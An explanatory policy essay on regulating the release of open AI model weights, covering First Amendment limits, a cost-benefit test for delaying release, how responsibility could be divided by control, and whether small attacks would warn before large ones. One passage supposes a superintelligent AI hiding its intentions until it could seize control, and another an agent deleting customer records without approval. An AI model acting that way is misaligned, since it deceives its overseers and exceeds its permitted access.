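Requiring American developers to get permission before publishing weights could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads weights the way programmers read source code, and most people download them to run them. But researchers do study weights and publish altered ones to share their findings.

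Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections. These might resemble the ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, allow a prompt court ruling, and bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected. A similar rule for weights would keep officials from blocking a release by never answering. It would also require them to assess a model quickly, which is difficult when a thorough study takes months.

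### When is a block justified?

The main reason to act before release is that a developer can publish weights later but can't take them back. Suppose that a period of testing would reliably show whether a model is dangerous. Waiting is then worthwhile if:

chance of danger × (harm prevented − benefit lost) > cost of waiting

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it would do 10,000 units of harm and 100 units of good. Waiting would prevent an expected net loss of 0.02 × 9,900 = 198 units and lose only 5, so the developer should wait. If the developer could recall every copy at the first sign of trouble, waiting would prevent only the harm done before the recall, and would be worth much less.

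Now suppose a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, so that 98 percent of both the harm and the good will happen anyway. The left side falls to 0.02 × (200 − 2), or about 4, and waiting is no longer justified. The numbers are invented, but they show that irreversibility alone doesn't justify a block, which must also prevent harm that would otherwise happen.

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing project Drupal, sets two conditions for blocking a release in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). There must be clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move it to another country. Buytaert defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, not ordinary fraud. Writing in July, he had seen no public evidence that any open model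 had reached that level, but he expected one to do so eventually.

Until then, Buytaert would regulate each person or company according to what they control. Developers would be responsible for testing and the decision to release, download sites for showing where files came from and keeping them intact, product makers for what a model can access, and users for deliberate misuse. The law already divides responsibility for drunk driving this way, since drivers face alcohol limits and bars can lose their licences. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to prevent misuse.

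This works well for accidents. If a company's AI agent can delete its customers' records without approval, the company can change the agent's permissions, no matter who published the weights. It works less well against a criminal with a private copy, who controls every safeguard at the point of use. Punishment may deter some criminals, but not someone willing to die in an attack, and it can't undo a mass killing.

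The demand for clear evidence also raises the question of who must produce it. A government usually can't show what a modified model could do unless the developer has tested modified versions or given outsiders the weights before release. Without a duty to do either, a developer could keep a release from being blocked by not looking for evidence of danger. Buytaert supports requiring developers to test, and the argument depends on such duties. Tech Policy Press similarly rejects a ban on open models but would require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

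### Harms that give warning

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks whether society would get a warning before the worst happened. He argues that the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after a small one, so people worried about AI should spend their limited political influence on early action only where the first warning would come too late.

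Takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such a system would try to hide its intentions until it could win. Alexander doesn't think this risk justifies a fight over open weights now, since closed models are about six months ahead and the danger would appear in them first. Criminal hacking doesn't meet the condition, because it would cause billions of dollars of damage and governments would then act long before the internet collapsed.

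It is less clear whether a small biological attack would come before a large one. Alexander notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero, and expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An attack that killed two people would then provoke a ban. Alexander acknowledges that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack before a large one, but thinks that AI would also make attempts more frequent.

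The argument is persuasive about politics, but it gives too little weight to irreversibility. A ban after the first attack could stop later releases and press hosting companies to drop the model, but the attackers' copies would still work. For hacking, a late response may be good enough, because defenders can keep patching their software and better models make old ones less useful. A late response to a biological attack is more dangerous, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months. If the model used in a small first attack could also help with a much larger one, the ban would come too late.
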